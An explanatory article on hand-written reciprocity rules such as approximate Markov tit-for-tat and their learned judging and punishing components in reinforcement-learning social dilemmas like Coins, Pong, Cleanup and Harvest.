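# Learned components inside hand-written reciprocity rules for AI agents

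## Reciprocity rules and the games they are used in

A reciprocity rule is a strategy for repeated dealings with a partner, in which a player cooperates if the partner cooperates and retaliates if the partner cheats. The best known is tit-for-tat, which became famous through computer tournaments around 1980. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to games that resemble simple video games, where players move about a screen, collect things and get in each other's way. Their agents follow a short hand-written rule that sets when they cooperate, when they punish and for how long. The rule relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour through training instead of following instructions written by a person. Anyone can read the rule, but how much it reveals about the agent depends on how much is left to the networks, which depends on the game.

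### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

All the games below are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by cheating a cooperator, but all do better if all cooperate than if all cheat. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) made standard, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points per round for each player, which is still less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

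Two self-interested players who meet once will both defect. They will also defect in every round if they know how many rounds they will play, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. When the end is uncertain, players can do better by cooperating. To find out which strategies do well in that case, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and played fourteen of them, plus one that moved at random, against each other. The simplest program, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and called for new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again.

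Axelrod concluded from the tournament data that four properties tend to make a strategy succeed. The strategy should be nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It should be provocable, meaning that it responds to an uncalled-for defection, and forgiving, meaning that it can resume cooperation afterwards. It should also be clear enough for the other player to recognise its pattern and adapt to it. Clarity matters because tit-for-tat never beats its partner. It does well only by getting the partner to cooperate, and the partner has little reason to cooperate if the responses look arbitrary.

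The strength of that inducement depends on how much players discount the future. Suppose a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates that, against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation is then worth 15 points, permanent defection 9, and alternating between the two about 13.9, so cooperation is best. If a point in the next round is worth only 0.6 of a point now, the figures are 7.5, 6.5 and about 7.8. Alternating is then best, because a single round of retaliation is too mild to deter an impatient player. In this game, cooperation is the best of the three only when a point in the next round is worth more than two thirds of a point now.

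Such a calculation is possible because the rule is fully readable. Everything a partner needs to know about a tit-for-tat player is which of two moves comes next, and that is always the partner's own last move. "Defect" is a labelled move, both players see it as soon as the round is over, and so nobody has to infer anything. Axelrod assumed as much when he set up the problem: his players recognise each other and remember what has passed between them. He also stressed speed, since the longer a defection goes undetected, the more it looks as if defection pays. In the prisoner's dilemma the delay is one round and the detection is certain. (When players see only a noisy signal of each other's moves, a punishment rule will sometimes hit an innocent partner.)

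### Games with many steps

A Markov game is a game of many steps in which the players' actions change a shared state and yield each player a reward. A two-player Markov game consists of a set of possible states, the actions open to each player, a transition function, and a reward function for each player. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions. In Coins, for example, the state is the position of the two players and of any coin on the board, an action is a step in one of four directions, and the transition function moves the players and occasionally adds a new coin. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is the special case with a single state.

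A policy maps what a player observes to the probabilities of its actions. Part of a policy might be, for example, "if my coin lies to the left, step left nine times in ten." In the games below, a neural network represents the policy, instead of written rules like this one.

A value function gives the total discounted future reward that a player can expect from a given state if both players follow given policies. Two players who always cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the discount of 0.8, each have a value of 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 3 + ... = 15. A Q function gives the expected total discounted reward from a state after a particular action, if both players follow the given policies afterwards. If one player defects once and both then cooperate forever, the Q value of that defection is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, while the Q value of cooperating is 15. The single defection therefore gains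 the player 2, assuming the other player does not retaliate.

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), agents trained this way in Coins, each rewarded only for its own points, learned to grab coins of every colour. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the game. To estimate the value of a step to the left in Coins, a program can copy the current position, take the step, play on for some number of moves, repeat this many times and average the points. This estimates the step's Q value without a formula, but it requires a lot of computation during play.

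In single-state games, actions are labelled as cooperation or defection, but in games with many states they are not. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." In their example, players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself, so the researchers measured how often a policy fires. They called policies below one threshold cooperative and those above a second, higher threshold defecting, and left those in between unclassified. They had to choose the measure and the thresholds themselves. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that an agent's place on such a scale may change over time.

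### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Two players move on a 5 by 5 board, and each has a colour. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, when the board has no coins, a coin of random colour appears on a random square with probability 0.1 per step. A player who walks onto any coin gets 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint score if the player of its colour takes it and subtracts 1 otherwise. If both players chase every coin, about half go to the wrong player and the joint score averages about zero.

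In Coins, the actions are up, down, left and right, none of which is defection in itself. A move may take the partner's coin, the player's own coin or, most of the time, no coin at all. But taking a coin of the wrong colour is a recognisable event, so Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, could write a measure of conduct by hand. It subtracts 1 for each wrong coin and gives older offences less weight. The measure misses a player who heads for the partner's coin and arrives too late. Eccles and colleagues also changed the game so that every empty square can produce a coin at each step, and for that reason they did not compare their scores numerically with earlier ones.

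The Pong Player's Dilemma is a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player who scores a point gets a reward of 1 and the other player loses 2. Each point lowers their combined reward by 1, so they do best together by keeping the ball in play forever. Agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained on the combined reward learned to do roughly that, hitting the ball gently back and forth, while agents trained on their own reward tried to win.

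Here even the recognisable event is missing. The actions move a paddle, and the same movement can return an easy ball or a winning one, depending on where the ball hits the paddle. The damage shows up only later, when the partner misses, and a partner can also miss an easy ball. Two agents trained to cooperate still averaged −1 each per game. Since each point lowers the pair's total reward by 1, this implies that they scored roughly two points per game. A rule that punished every lost point would also punish these unintended ones.

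Both games are still prisoner's dilemmas when players choose whole policies instead of single moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich matched their cooperative and selfish policies against each other, and the average scores were in the same order as Axelrod's payoffs.

| Score to a player who… | Prisoner's dilemma (one round) | Coins (whole game) | Pong Player's Dilemma (whole game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects against a cooperator | 5 | 109 | 13 |
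| cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 68 | −1 |
| defects against a defector | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| cooperates with a defector | 0 | −56 | −26 |

So the dilemma is still present in the richer game. But during a match, a player sees only steps and paddle movements, and must infer from these which row of the table applies.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest are group games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses groups of five. Each player sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself. In both games an apple is worth 1 point, and every player has a fining beam that takes 1 point from the player who fires it and 50 from the player it hits.

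In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Each game starts with the river already too dirty for apples to grow. Players can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn nothing for it, and whoever leaves the field to clean gives up apples that others will eat. Each player does better by staying in the field as long as somebody else cleans, but if everyone stays, there are no apples to eat.

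The best joint play has some players cleaning while others eat, as Eccles and colleagues note, so eating without cleaning is not necessarily defection. In the successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five players consistently did large amounts of cleaning. A judge that treated time in the field as cheating would label the other three cheats, although the group was doing well. Whether a player eating apples is free-riding depends on how dirty the river is and who else is cleaning it, and much of this may be out of view of the player who has to decide. Use of the fining beam is also ambiguous, since firing at an idler and firing at a cleaner are the same action.

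In Harvest, which has no river, apples grow back in place at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two steps. The chance of regrowth per time step is 0.05 with three or more neighbouring apples, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. If the number of neighbours doesn't change, an apple takes an average of 20 steps to grow back in a dense patch and 200 beside a single apple. A patch picked bare stays bare until the game ends at 1,000 steps. Each player gains by picking fast, but a group that picks fast strips the map early and has no apples left to pick.

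In Harvest, cooperators and non-cooperators all eat apples, but they differ in which apples they eat and how soon. The harm a player does also depends on the other players, because a pace that would be harmless for one player in a patch can destroy it when three others are there too. Eccles and colleagues found no clear measure of good conduct in this game, so they used an approximation that scores each apple taken by the number of apples near it, up to three. This score reflects the regrowth rule fairly well, but it doesn't show who is to blame when several players thin out a patch together.

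Researchers still use these games. *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite for learning agents, includes Coins and versions of Cleanup and Harvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) treats Cleanup and Harvest, now with seven players each, as standard benchmarks.

### What the rule leaves open

Using tit-for-tat in these games requires three things that the prisoner's dilemma has built in. The first is a way to judge the partner by turning a stream of steps, shots and pickups into a verdict or score that the rule can act on. The component that does this, here called the judge, needs some form of memory because, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, a single image of Coins or Pong doesn't show how the partner behaved earlier.

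Cooperating in these games also takes skill, such as reaching one's own coins quickly or keeping a rally going, whereas in simpler games it only meant choosing a move. Punishing takes skill too. Cleanup and Harvest provide a beam for it, but in Coins and Pong a player can hurt the partner only by playing the game well against them, for as long as the rule prescribes. Hughes and colleagues judged it infeasible to derive cooperating and defecting policies analytically in games this complex, so they used training to find them. Lerer and Peysakhovich also used training for their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It has one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and it judges its partner by what the partner gains from departing from the cooperative policy.

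## What the written rule fixes and what training fills in

The written part of approximate Markov tit-for-tat fits in a few lines. The agent keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating and a countdown of the punishment steps that remain. Both start at zero. At every step of the game, the agent does the following:

- It works out the debit for the partner's latest action, which is the estimated gain the partner made by departing from the cooperative policy.
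- If the countdown is at zero, it follows the cooperative policy and adds the debit to the running total.
- If the countdown is above zero, it follows the punishing policy and lowers the countdown by one.
- If the running total is above a threshold, T, it sets the countdown to a punishment length, k, and puts the running total back to zero.

A severity setting, α (alpha), helps determine k. The agent starts by cooperating, tolerates its partner's small gains from defecting until they total more than T, punishes for k steps and then cooperates again. In Axelrod's terms it is nice, provocable and forgiving, and a reader can see this without knowing about neural networks. Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote these lines and left T and α for a person to set, and training supplied most of the rest.

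| Line of the algorithm | What a person wrote | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the latest action | The formula for the debit | The values that go into the formula |
| Cooperate | When to do it | Every action while cooperating |
| Punish | When to do it, and the countdown | Every action while punishing |
| Start a punishment | The threshold T, the severity α and the reset | The length k, worked out from the trained policies |
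| Return to cooperation | All of it: the agent returns when the countdown reaches zero | Nothing |

Both policies come from self-play, but each copy receives the pair's combined reward when training the cooperative policy and only its own reward when training the punishing policy.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, built their own version of the agent and described such rules in more general terms. They define a norm as a set of policies for each player that comply with it, policies for punishing, and a judging rule that returns true or false based on the history of play. In their agents, as in the original, the policies are trained and the switching between them is "hard-coded". The judging rule compares a number that comes out of training with a threshold that a person set, so someone who reads the threshold still doesn't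 know which actions will exceed it.

### How the agent computes the debit

The formula for the debit is

debit = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)

where s is the state, a is the action the partner took, and c is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place. Q is the partner's Q function when both players follow their cooperative policies from the next step on. For the single defection worked out earlier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the debit is 2.

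Nobody can write down the Q function for Coins or Pong, so the agent estimates the debit with rollouts. It first checks what its own copy of the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's position. If the partner did the same, the debit is zero. If the partner did something else, the agent simulates the game from that point many times with the partner's actual action and many times with the cooperative one. Both simulated players follow the cooperative policies afterwards. The difference between the partner's average rewards in the two sets of simulations is the debit. (Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried to have a network learn the debit.)

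Suppose the partner in Coins stands next to a coin of the agent's colour and takes it. The partner gains 1 point at once, and the next coin can appear a little sooner because the board is now empty, so the debit is slightly more than 1. In the simulated continuation, the partner always goes back to cooperating and leaves the coin alone, so its earlier steps towards the coin have debits near zero and the agent doesn't react until the partner takes the coin.

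The same calculation can handle Pong, where the harm comes later and no single movement counts as defection. If a hard shot makes the agent miss in 60 per cent of the simulations and a gentle one in 5 per cent (invented figures), the hard shot has a debit of about 0.55. Nobody has to define a hard shot. But the debit depends on the agent's cooperative policy, which plays the agent's side in the simulations. If that policy got better at returning hard shots, the same shot would have a smaller debit.

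The debit measures how much the partner gains from an action rather than how much the agent loses. When the partner steals a coin in Coins, the agent loses 2 points, but the debit records only the partner's gain of about 1. An action that hurts the agent without benefiting the partner would not register at all. In Cleanup, for example, a partner who fined the agent would lose 1 point to take away 50, and the debit would be negative unless the fine later benefited the partner.

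Stastny and colleagues found a case of this kind in an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the combined payoff, which means choosing B, and others to avoid inequality, which favours S. When the two kinds met, they chose differently and got nothing, but neither treated the other as a defector. A partner who insists on S gains nothing by it, so the written rule has no debit to add to its running total and stays in its cooperative setting.

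To compute the debit, the agent also needs a simulator of the game that it can start from the current position, and it needs the partner's reward function. Tit-for-tat requires neither. Stastny and colleagues note that their version relies on full knowledge of the partner's rewards during both training and play. They concede that this may be unrealistic outside the laboratory, since it is known to be hard to get people to disclose their preferences honestly.

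Simulation also adds noise. Stastny and colleagues observed that long rollouts made the debit vary so much that the agent detected defections that had not happened. This is expected in a game like Coins, where each further simulated step adds random coins to both averages while the true difference between them stays near 0 or 1. They therefore stopped using rollouts to compute the debit and compared only the immediate rewards from the actual action and the simulated cooperative one. This works in Coins because stealing a coin affects rewards immediately. It would fail in Pong, which they did not use, because the reward for a hard shot arrives many steps later. The debit formula may thus have to change from game to game, even though the four-line rule that uses it stays the same.

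### How long a punishment lasts

Tit-for-tat punishes for one round because one round is the unit of its game. A single step of hostile play in Coins may cost the partner nothing, so the agent has to work out how many steps it takes to make cheating unprofitable. It chooses k so that

V(cooperation) − V(k steps of punishment, then cooperation) > α × debit

where both values are the partner's expected future rewards from the current state. In words, the partner must lose more from the punishment than α times what it gained. The inequality printed in the paper has its sign reversed, but the sentence that explains it and the proof in the appendix both go in the direction given here. The pseudocode is also inconsistent about the quantity that α multiplies. One line has the threshold T and the line above it has the running total. The two are nearly equal when many small debits have added up, but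 a single large offence can carry the total far past T, and only the running total would make the punishment fit it.

Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring discounting, that the debit is 1, α is 2, and each step of punishment reduces the partner's reward by 0.1. The total reduction has to exceed 2, so the punishment must last more than 20 steps, and the agent punishes for 21. A person chose only α. The debit came from simulating the cooperative policies, and the 0.1 depends on how well the punishing policy obstructs the partner. A less effective policy that reduces the partner's reward by 0.05 per step would need more than 40 steps. Two agents with the same written rule and the same settings can therefore punish the same offence for very different lengths of time.

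The agent also finds k by simulation, so the length of its rollouts limits the values of k it can consider. Stastny and colleagues used 20-step rollouts for this, which are too short for the 21-step punishment in the example.

A higher α makes the partner lose more by cheating, but it also makes both players lose more from a false alarm. A higher T lets the agent tolerate more error in its estimates, but it also lets the partner gain up to T through small cheats before the agent punishes it. The running total limits this gain because it doesn't fade with time, so small cheats add up until they trigger a punishment.

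Once the countdown ends, the agent cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, keeps defecting as long as the partner does. A partner who always defects therefore gets a new chance to exploit the agent after each punishment, as Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge. How much the agent loses depends on how long the punishment lasts compared with the time the running total takes to reach T again.

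### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove, as Theorem 1 of their paper, that a partner who wants only its own reward can do no better against the agent than to cooperate with it. If both players are agents of this kind, they cooperate throughout. The proof rests on four premises:

- The agent has exact policies and exact Q functions, with no noise in them.
- The cooperative policies are interchangeable. Any cooperative policy for one player can meet any cooperative policy for the other, and the payoffs are the same.
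- The punishing policies are an equilibrium even when the players follow them for a limited time. While the agent punishes for k steps before returning to cooperation, the partner can do no better than to follow the punishing policy for those k steps and then cooperate too.
- The partner's value under lasting cooperation exceeds its value under lasting punishment by more than d*/δ, where d* is the most it can gain from a single departure and δ is the discount.

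The last premise ensures that a sufficient punishment exists. The partner takes its gain now and the punishment starts one step later, so the partner discounts the loss from the punishment by a factor of δ. To outweigh a gain of d*, that loss, measured from when the punishment starts, must be more than d*/δ.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets all four premises if players care enough about the future. Here d* is 2, and each round of mutual defection gives a player 2 less than mutual cooperation. The total loss from lasting punishment, 2/(1 − δ), exceeds 2/δ whenever δ is above one half. Tit-for-tat needs a δ above two thirds, so it falls short at 0.6. At that δ, the loss from punishment has to exceed 2/0.6, or about 3.33. Two rounds of punishment take away 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, which isn't enough, and three take away 3.92. An agent that adjusts the length of its punishment would therefore defect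 for three rounds, making cooperation the better choice for its partner. This improves on tit-for-tat, and in this game it takes only arithmetic, with no training.

The premises hold less well with trained networks. The first fails outright, since a trained policy only approximates the best one, and an average over a limited number of simulations only approximates a Q value. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore say the agent's properties hold "up to function approximation". The theorem does not specify how much error is allowable before the guarantee fails, so an engineer cannot use it to judge whether a particular network is accurate enough.

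Whether cooperative policies are interchangeable depends on the game as well as the training. In Coins, the one obvious way to cooperate is for each player to take its own coins. Stastny and colleagues designed a variant with two ways to cooperate. In the first, the players always take a kind of coin that gives a reward only if both step on it together. This produces the highest total reward but benefits one player more than the other. In the second, which is fairer, the player who benefits less sometimes takes a coin of its own. An agent trained for the highest total counted some of these pickups as defection and punished them.

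Scores ranged from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result by either standard. Pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 when it was the highest total and 0.95 when it was less inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard. Here the premise would fail even if the agent's policies were perfect by their own standard.

The premise about punishment is hard to check. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium for any number of rounds, because nothing carries over from one round to the next. In Coins, the players' positions carry over, so a partner may do better in the last few steps of a punishment by moving to a good spot for the cooperation that follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich note in passing that the premise may hold only approximately. They also report that self-play between selfish agents can have trouble converging,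 in which case the punishing policy isn't quite an equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues departed further from the theorem. Their punishing policy minimises the partner's reward instead of maximising the agent's own. This may deter better, but it need not be an equilibrium, since the punisher may give up some of its own reward to harm the partner.

On the last premise, the scores suggest that an agent has plenty to lose from punishment, since two cooperators outscore two defectors in both Coins and Pong. But these scores are averages over whole games, and the premise has to hold at every point where a punishment may begin. It also depends on the punishing policy that training happened to produce, because an agent loses less when the punisher is weak.

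### The tournament

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the trained agents, so the case for them depends on how they perform. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the policies 100 times for Coins and 18 times for Pong, and played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They compared the strategies on three measures. The first is a strategy's average score when it plays against itself. The second, safety, is the strategy's score against a defector minus a defector's score against another defector. Safety is zero if the strategy loses nothing by not defecting, and negative if a defector can exploit it. The third, the incentive to cooperate, is a cooperating partner's score against the strategy minus a defecting partner's score against it. If it is positive, the partner does better by cooperating.

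| Strategy in Coins | Score with itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is the only one of the four that gives its partner a reason to cooperate. An unconditional cooperator does slightly better when paired with another unconditional cooperator, but a partner gains 41 points by defecting against it, whereas defecting against approximate Markov tit-for-tat loses the partner 33 points.

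The safety score of −16 means that the agent averages −14 against a defector, whereas an unconditional cooperator averages −56. The rule therefore prevents most of the exploitation, but some loss is unavoidable for an agent that starts by cooperating and returns to cooperation after each punishment. The defector still does fairly well. If a cooperating partner scores in the sixties, as the agent does with a copy of itself, a defecting partner must score around 30, which is about half as much but far more than the 2 points it would get against another defector.

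When the agent plays against itself, it scores 5 points less than two unconditional cooperators do. Both kinds of player use the same cooperative policy, and with exact debits two such agents would never punish each other, so the missing points were presumably lost to mistaken punishments. In Coins, this loss is small compared with the protection the agent gets in return.

Pong allows less room for differences. The whole-game scores imply that an unconditional cooperator scores −1 with itself, with a safety of −19 and an incentive of −14. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that their agent maintained cooperation in this game too. All these matches were between fixed strategies; in a separate experiment, the partner learned while playing.

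### The Grim variant

Grim is a version of the agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich included for comparison. It follows its cooperative policy until the partner takes any action that policy would not have taken, then follows the punishing policy for the rest of the game. As the table shows, it performed almost the same as an agent that always defects. Against an unconditional cooperator, it scored 109 and the cooperator scored −56, the same scores as with a pure defector. Grim must have started punishing cooperative partners so early that the initial cooperation barely affected the scores.

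The idea is adapted from *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012), where strictness makes sense because one calculation produces both players' strategies. Each player knows exactly what the other should be doing, so it can reliably tell when the other departs from the plan. The algorithm is for two players who repeatedly play the same Markov game. It works out the payoff each player can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, then searches for the joint play that gives the worse-off player the largest improvement on that payoff. It also gives each player an attack strategy, which holds the other down to its guaranteed payoff and serves as a threat. The algorithm computes all of this by solving the game numerically to any desired accuracy, without training networks, in small grid worlds where two players walk to goals.

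Trained cooperators have no such common plan. Suppose a player's own coin lies two squares up and two to the left. Going up first is as good as going left first, so two policies may differ on this while both take only their own coins. An empty board allows even more harmless differences. Grim counts each difference as a violation. If two cooperative policies agreed on 90 per cent of steps (again an invented figure), they would have only about a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without a disagreement. The debit avoids most of this trouble because it is based on what the partner gained. A harmless detour gains nothing, so it adds only simulation noise to the running total.

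Grim and approximate Markov tit-for-tat use the same kinds of trained policies, and both cooperate until the partner defects, then punish. They differ in what they count as defection and how long they punish, and these differences make approximate Markov tit-for-tat a successful conditional cooperator while Grim behaves almost exactly like a defector. Grim's written rule is shorter and simpler, but a reader would badly misjudge the agent's behavior without also knowing how often trained cooperators differ in the steps they choose.

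The comparison doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the judge and how much to the response, because Grim changes both. A strict judge with a short punishment would probably still do badly, since each return to cooperation would last only until the next harmless difference. A permanent punishment with the debit as judge might do much better in a short game, when false alarms are rare, but in a long game a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. The tournament included neither combination. A later agent from the same researchers, consequentialist conditional cooperation, uses a different judge, based on the rewards the agent itself receives.

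## Value functions that decide whether a partner has defected

An agent can use a value function to judge whether a partner has defected because the function estimates the results of actions that nobody took. When a partner in Coins takes a step, the agent can observe what follows, but to judge the step it also needs to know what would have followed from a different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this a counterfactual question. Researchers call a network that estimates such values a critic.

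An agent's score for its partner's action depends on whose reward the agent counts, what it compares the action with, and how it assumes both players will act afterwards. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the debit is how much more reward the partner can expect from its action than from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, assuming both players then cooperate. Agents that make other choices can judge the same action differently.

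### The partner's gain and the agent's loss

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators. Like approximate Markov tit-for-tat, they keep a running total, but theirs records how the partner's actions change the Reciprocator's own expected reward. The agents in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) also count their own losses, using a rule much like approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

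If the cooperative policies are perfect, they maximise the two players' combined reward, so that total cannot rise when the partner departs from them for a step. Any gain for the partner therefore means at least as large a loss for the agent. When the partner steals a coin, the agent loses about twice what the partner gains, so with the same threshold, a test based on the agent's losses would detect the defection sooner than one based on the partner's gains.

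The agent can lose even when the partner gains nothing. Suppose a coin of the partner's colour is on the board in Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of Coins, and the partner wanders around without picking it up. Both players lose, because no new coin can appear until this one is gone. The debit for each wasted step is zero or negative, so approximate Markov tit-for-tat would keep cooperating however long this lasted. An agent that counted its own losses would eventually punish the partner.

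Whether the agent should punish an idle partner depends on the purpose of punishment. An idle partner needs no punishment if the purpose is to make cheating unprofitable, since it already does worse than it would by cooperating. If the purpose is to limit the agent's losses, the partner's motive doesn't matter, but the agent will also punish clumsy partners, which won't make them more skilful. Judging partners by the agent's losses is also more practical because the agent needs to know only its own rewards.

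With trained policies, the partner can also gain without the agent losing anything. Suppose the partner cooperates but takes shorter routes to its own coins than the agent's cooperative policy would. Each shorter route earns the partner slightly more than that policy would have, so each adds a small positive debit. Over a long game, these debits could add up and trigger a punishment, even though the partner never took anything from the agent.

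The Reciprocators have no cooperative policy to use as a baseline, so they compare the partner's action with the average result of the partner's usual behavior in that state. The tally therefore measures how far the partner departs from its own habits. If a partner steals every coin it can reach, the average already includes the thefts, and one more barely changes the tally.

Zhou and colleagues tested a Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an agent that learned only to maximise its own reward. The Reciprocator at first learned something like tit-for-tat. As the partner's cooperation became predictable, the partner's measured influence fell to zero, so the Reciprocator had no reason to reciprocate and began to exploit it. The partner then defected more, which raised its measured influence and led the Reciprocator to cooperate again, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues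 also warn that a partner could manipulate the standard if the Reciprocator updated it after every game, so they train the standard on a store of earlier games.

### Rollouts and the learned debit network

Averaging enough rollouts of sufficient length estimates the Q value without systematic error. However, the estimate holds only for the agent's own trained policies, because the players are still the learned networks even in a perfect simulator.

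The same dependence appears outside games. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), researchers tested language-model agents that repair faults in computer networks. They scored each action by how much it changed the agent's chance of completing the repair. To estimate that change, they let the same agent continue four times from the state before the action and four times from the state after it. The score was zero for 75 of 102 actions that, by a separate measure, had changed how far the network was from being repaired. Some of these zeros may be due to the small number of continuations, since four runs can measure the chance only in steps of a quarter. But the score is also zero whenever the agent would have failed from both states or succeeded from both.

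With a learned Q network, the agent doesn't need to run simulations during play, so it uses much less computation. The agent feeds the network the current state, reads the values of the partner's action and the cooperative action, and subtracts one from the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried this, and they give two reasons why such a network is hard to train.

A value network tends to make the same error whenever a similar situation comes up, so its bias adds up over the steps of a game. Simulation noise is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so much of it cancels out in the running total. A network error that affects both actions equally does no harm, because it disappears when one action's estimated value is subtracted from the other's. Errors that favour one action over the other distort the total, such as a slight overestimate for every move the cooperative policy would not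 have made.

The network also has to be accurate for actions that cooperators never take. An agent normally learns values from the states and actions that its own policy produces. Two cooperators in Coins never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of the theft that the network is supposed to detect. A network trained on these games could learn either that any coin is worth a point or that only coins of one's own colour are. Both rules fit the data equally well, but theft gets a debit of about 1 under the first and about 0 under the second.

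Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution was a second stage of training. After both policies had finished training, one player followed a mixture of the cooperative policy, the selfish policy and random moves, while the other followed the cooperative policy throughout. These games included thefts and many other off-path states. The network still learned what each action is worth if both players cooperate afterwards, because for each step the training target was

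r + δ × Q(s′, c′)

where r is the immediate reward, δ is the discount, s′ is the next state and c′ is the action the cooperative policy would take there. What the first player actually did next doesn't enter into it.

In Coins, the resulting network was good enough to maintain cooperation, "though still not as efficient as rollouts". "Efficient" presumably refers to how well the agent played, since a network takes less computation than rollouts. Lerer and Peysakhovich give no scores for the network.

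Coins is an easy test for this method. Two players and at most one coin on 25 squares give roughly 30,000 possible positions, or about 120,000 combinations of position and move when the partner has four moves. The policies were originally trained for about 20 million steps, so a second stage a tenth as long could visit each combination more than a dozen times on average. Pong, which the agents learn from screen images, has far too many states for that, and Lerer and Peysakhovich report no learned debit for it. They leave better Q networks for complex games, and ways to combine them with rollouts, to future work.

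More recently, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, compared value networks with rollouts for training language models to solve mathematical problems. The value networks' predictions were biased, and the networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. A judge has to make the same kind of comparison when it ranks the partner's action against the cooperative one. Rollouts gave unbiased estimates and led to better-trained models. They are practical for language because a program can return to any point in a text by feeding the model everything up to that point. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that few other environments allow this.

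### Errors outside the training data

The trouble with actions that cooperators never take is an example of what Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named extrapolation error. A network makes this error when it gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that are missing from its training data. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the problem to three related causes:

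- The data may contain nothing similar to the action in question.
- In a game with chance events, a limited sample may misrepresent the odds.
- Training gives most weight to whatever is most common in the data, which may not be what matters for the policy under evaluation.

The error appeared in experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which a standard algorithm learned from stored experience without acting for itself. In one experiment, two learners trained on the same data, which one of them collected as it trained. That learner formed stable value estimates, while the other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value, and its estimates diverged.

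Such errors spread because a critic learns partly from its own estimates. The target for one state includes the estimated value of the next, so an overestimate there also raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. An agent that can act will eventually correct this by trying the overrated action, getting less than estimated and lowering the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the error remains. The same is true of a debit network once its training is over. Even if it kept learning during the match, its data after a theft would not show what would have happened if the partner had cooperated instead.

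The Hopper learner always prefers the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to select actions it has overestimated. The debit network evaluates a fixed cooperative policy, so its errors have no such built-in tendency towards overestimates. But a partner that learns during play may try many ways of cheating and keep the ones that go unpunished, in which case it will tend to find those that the network underrates.

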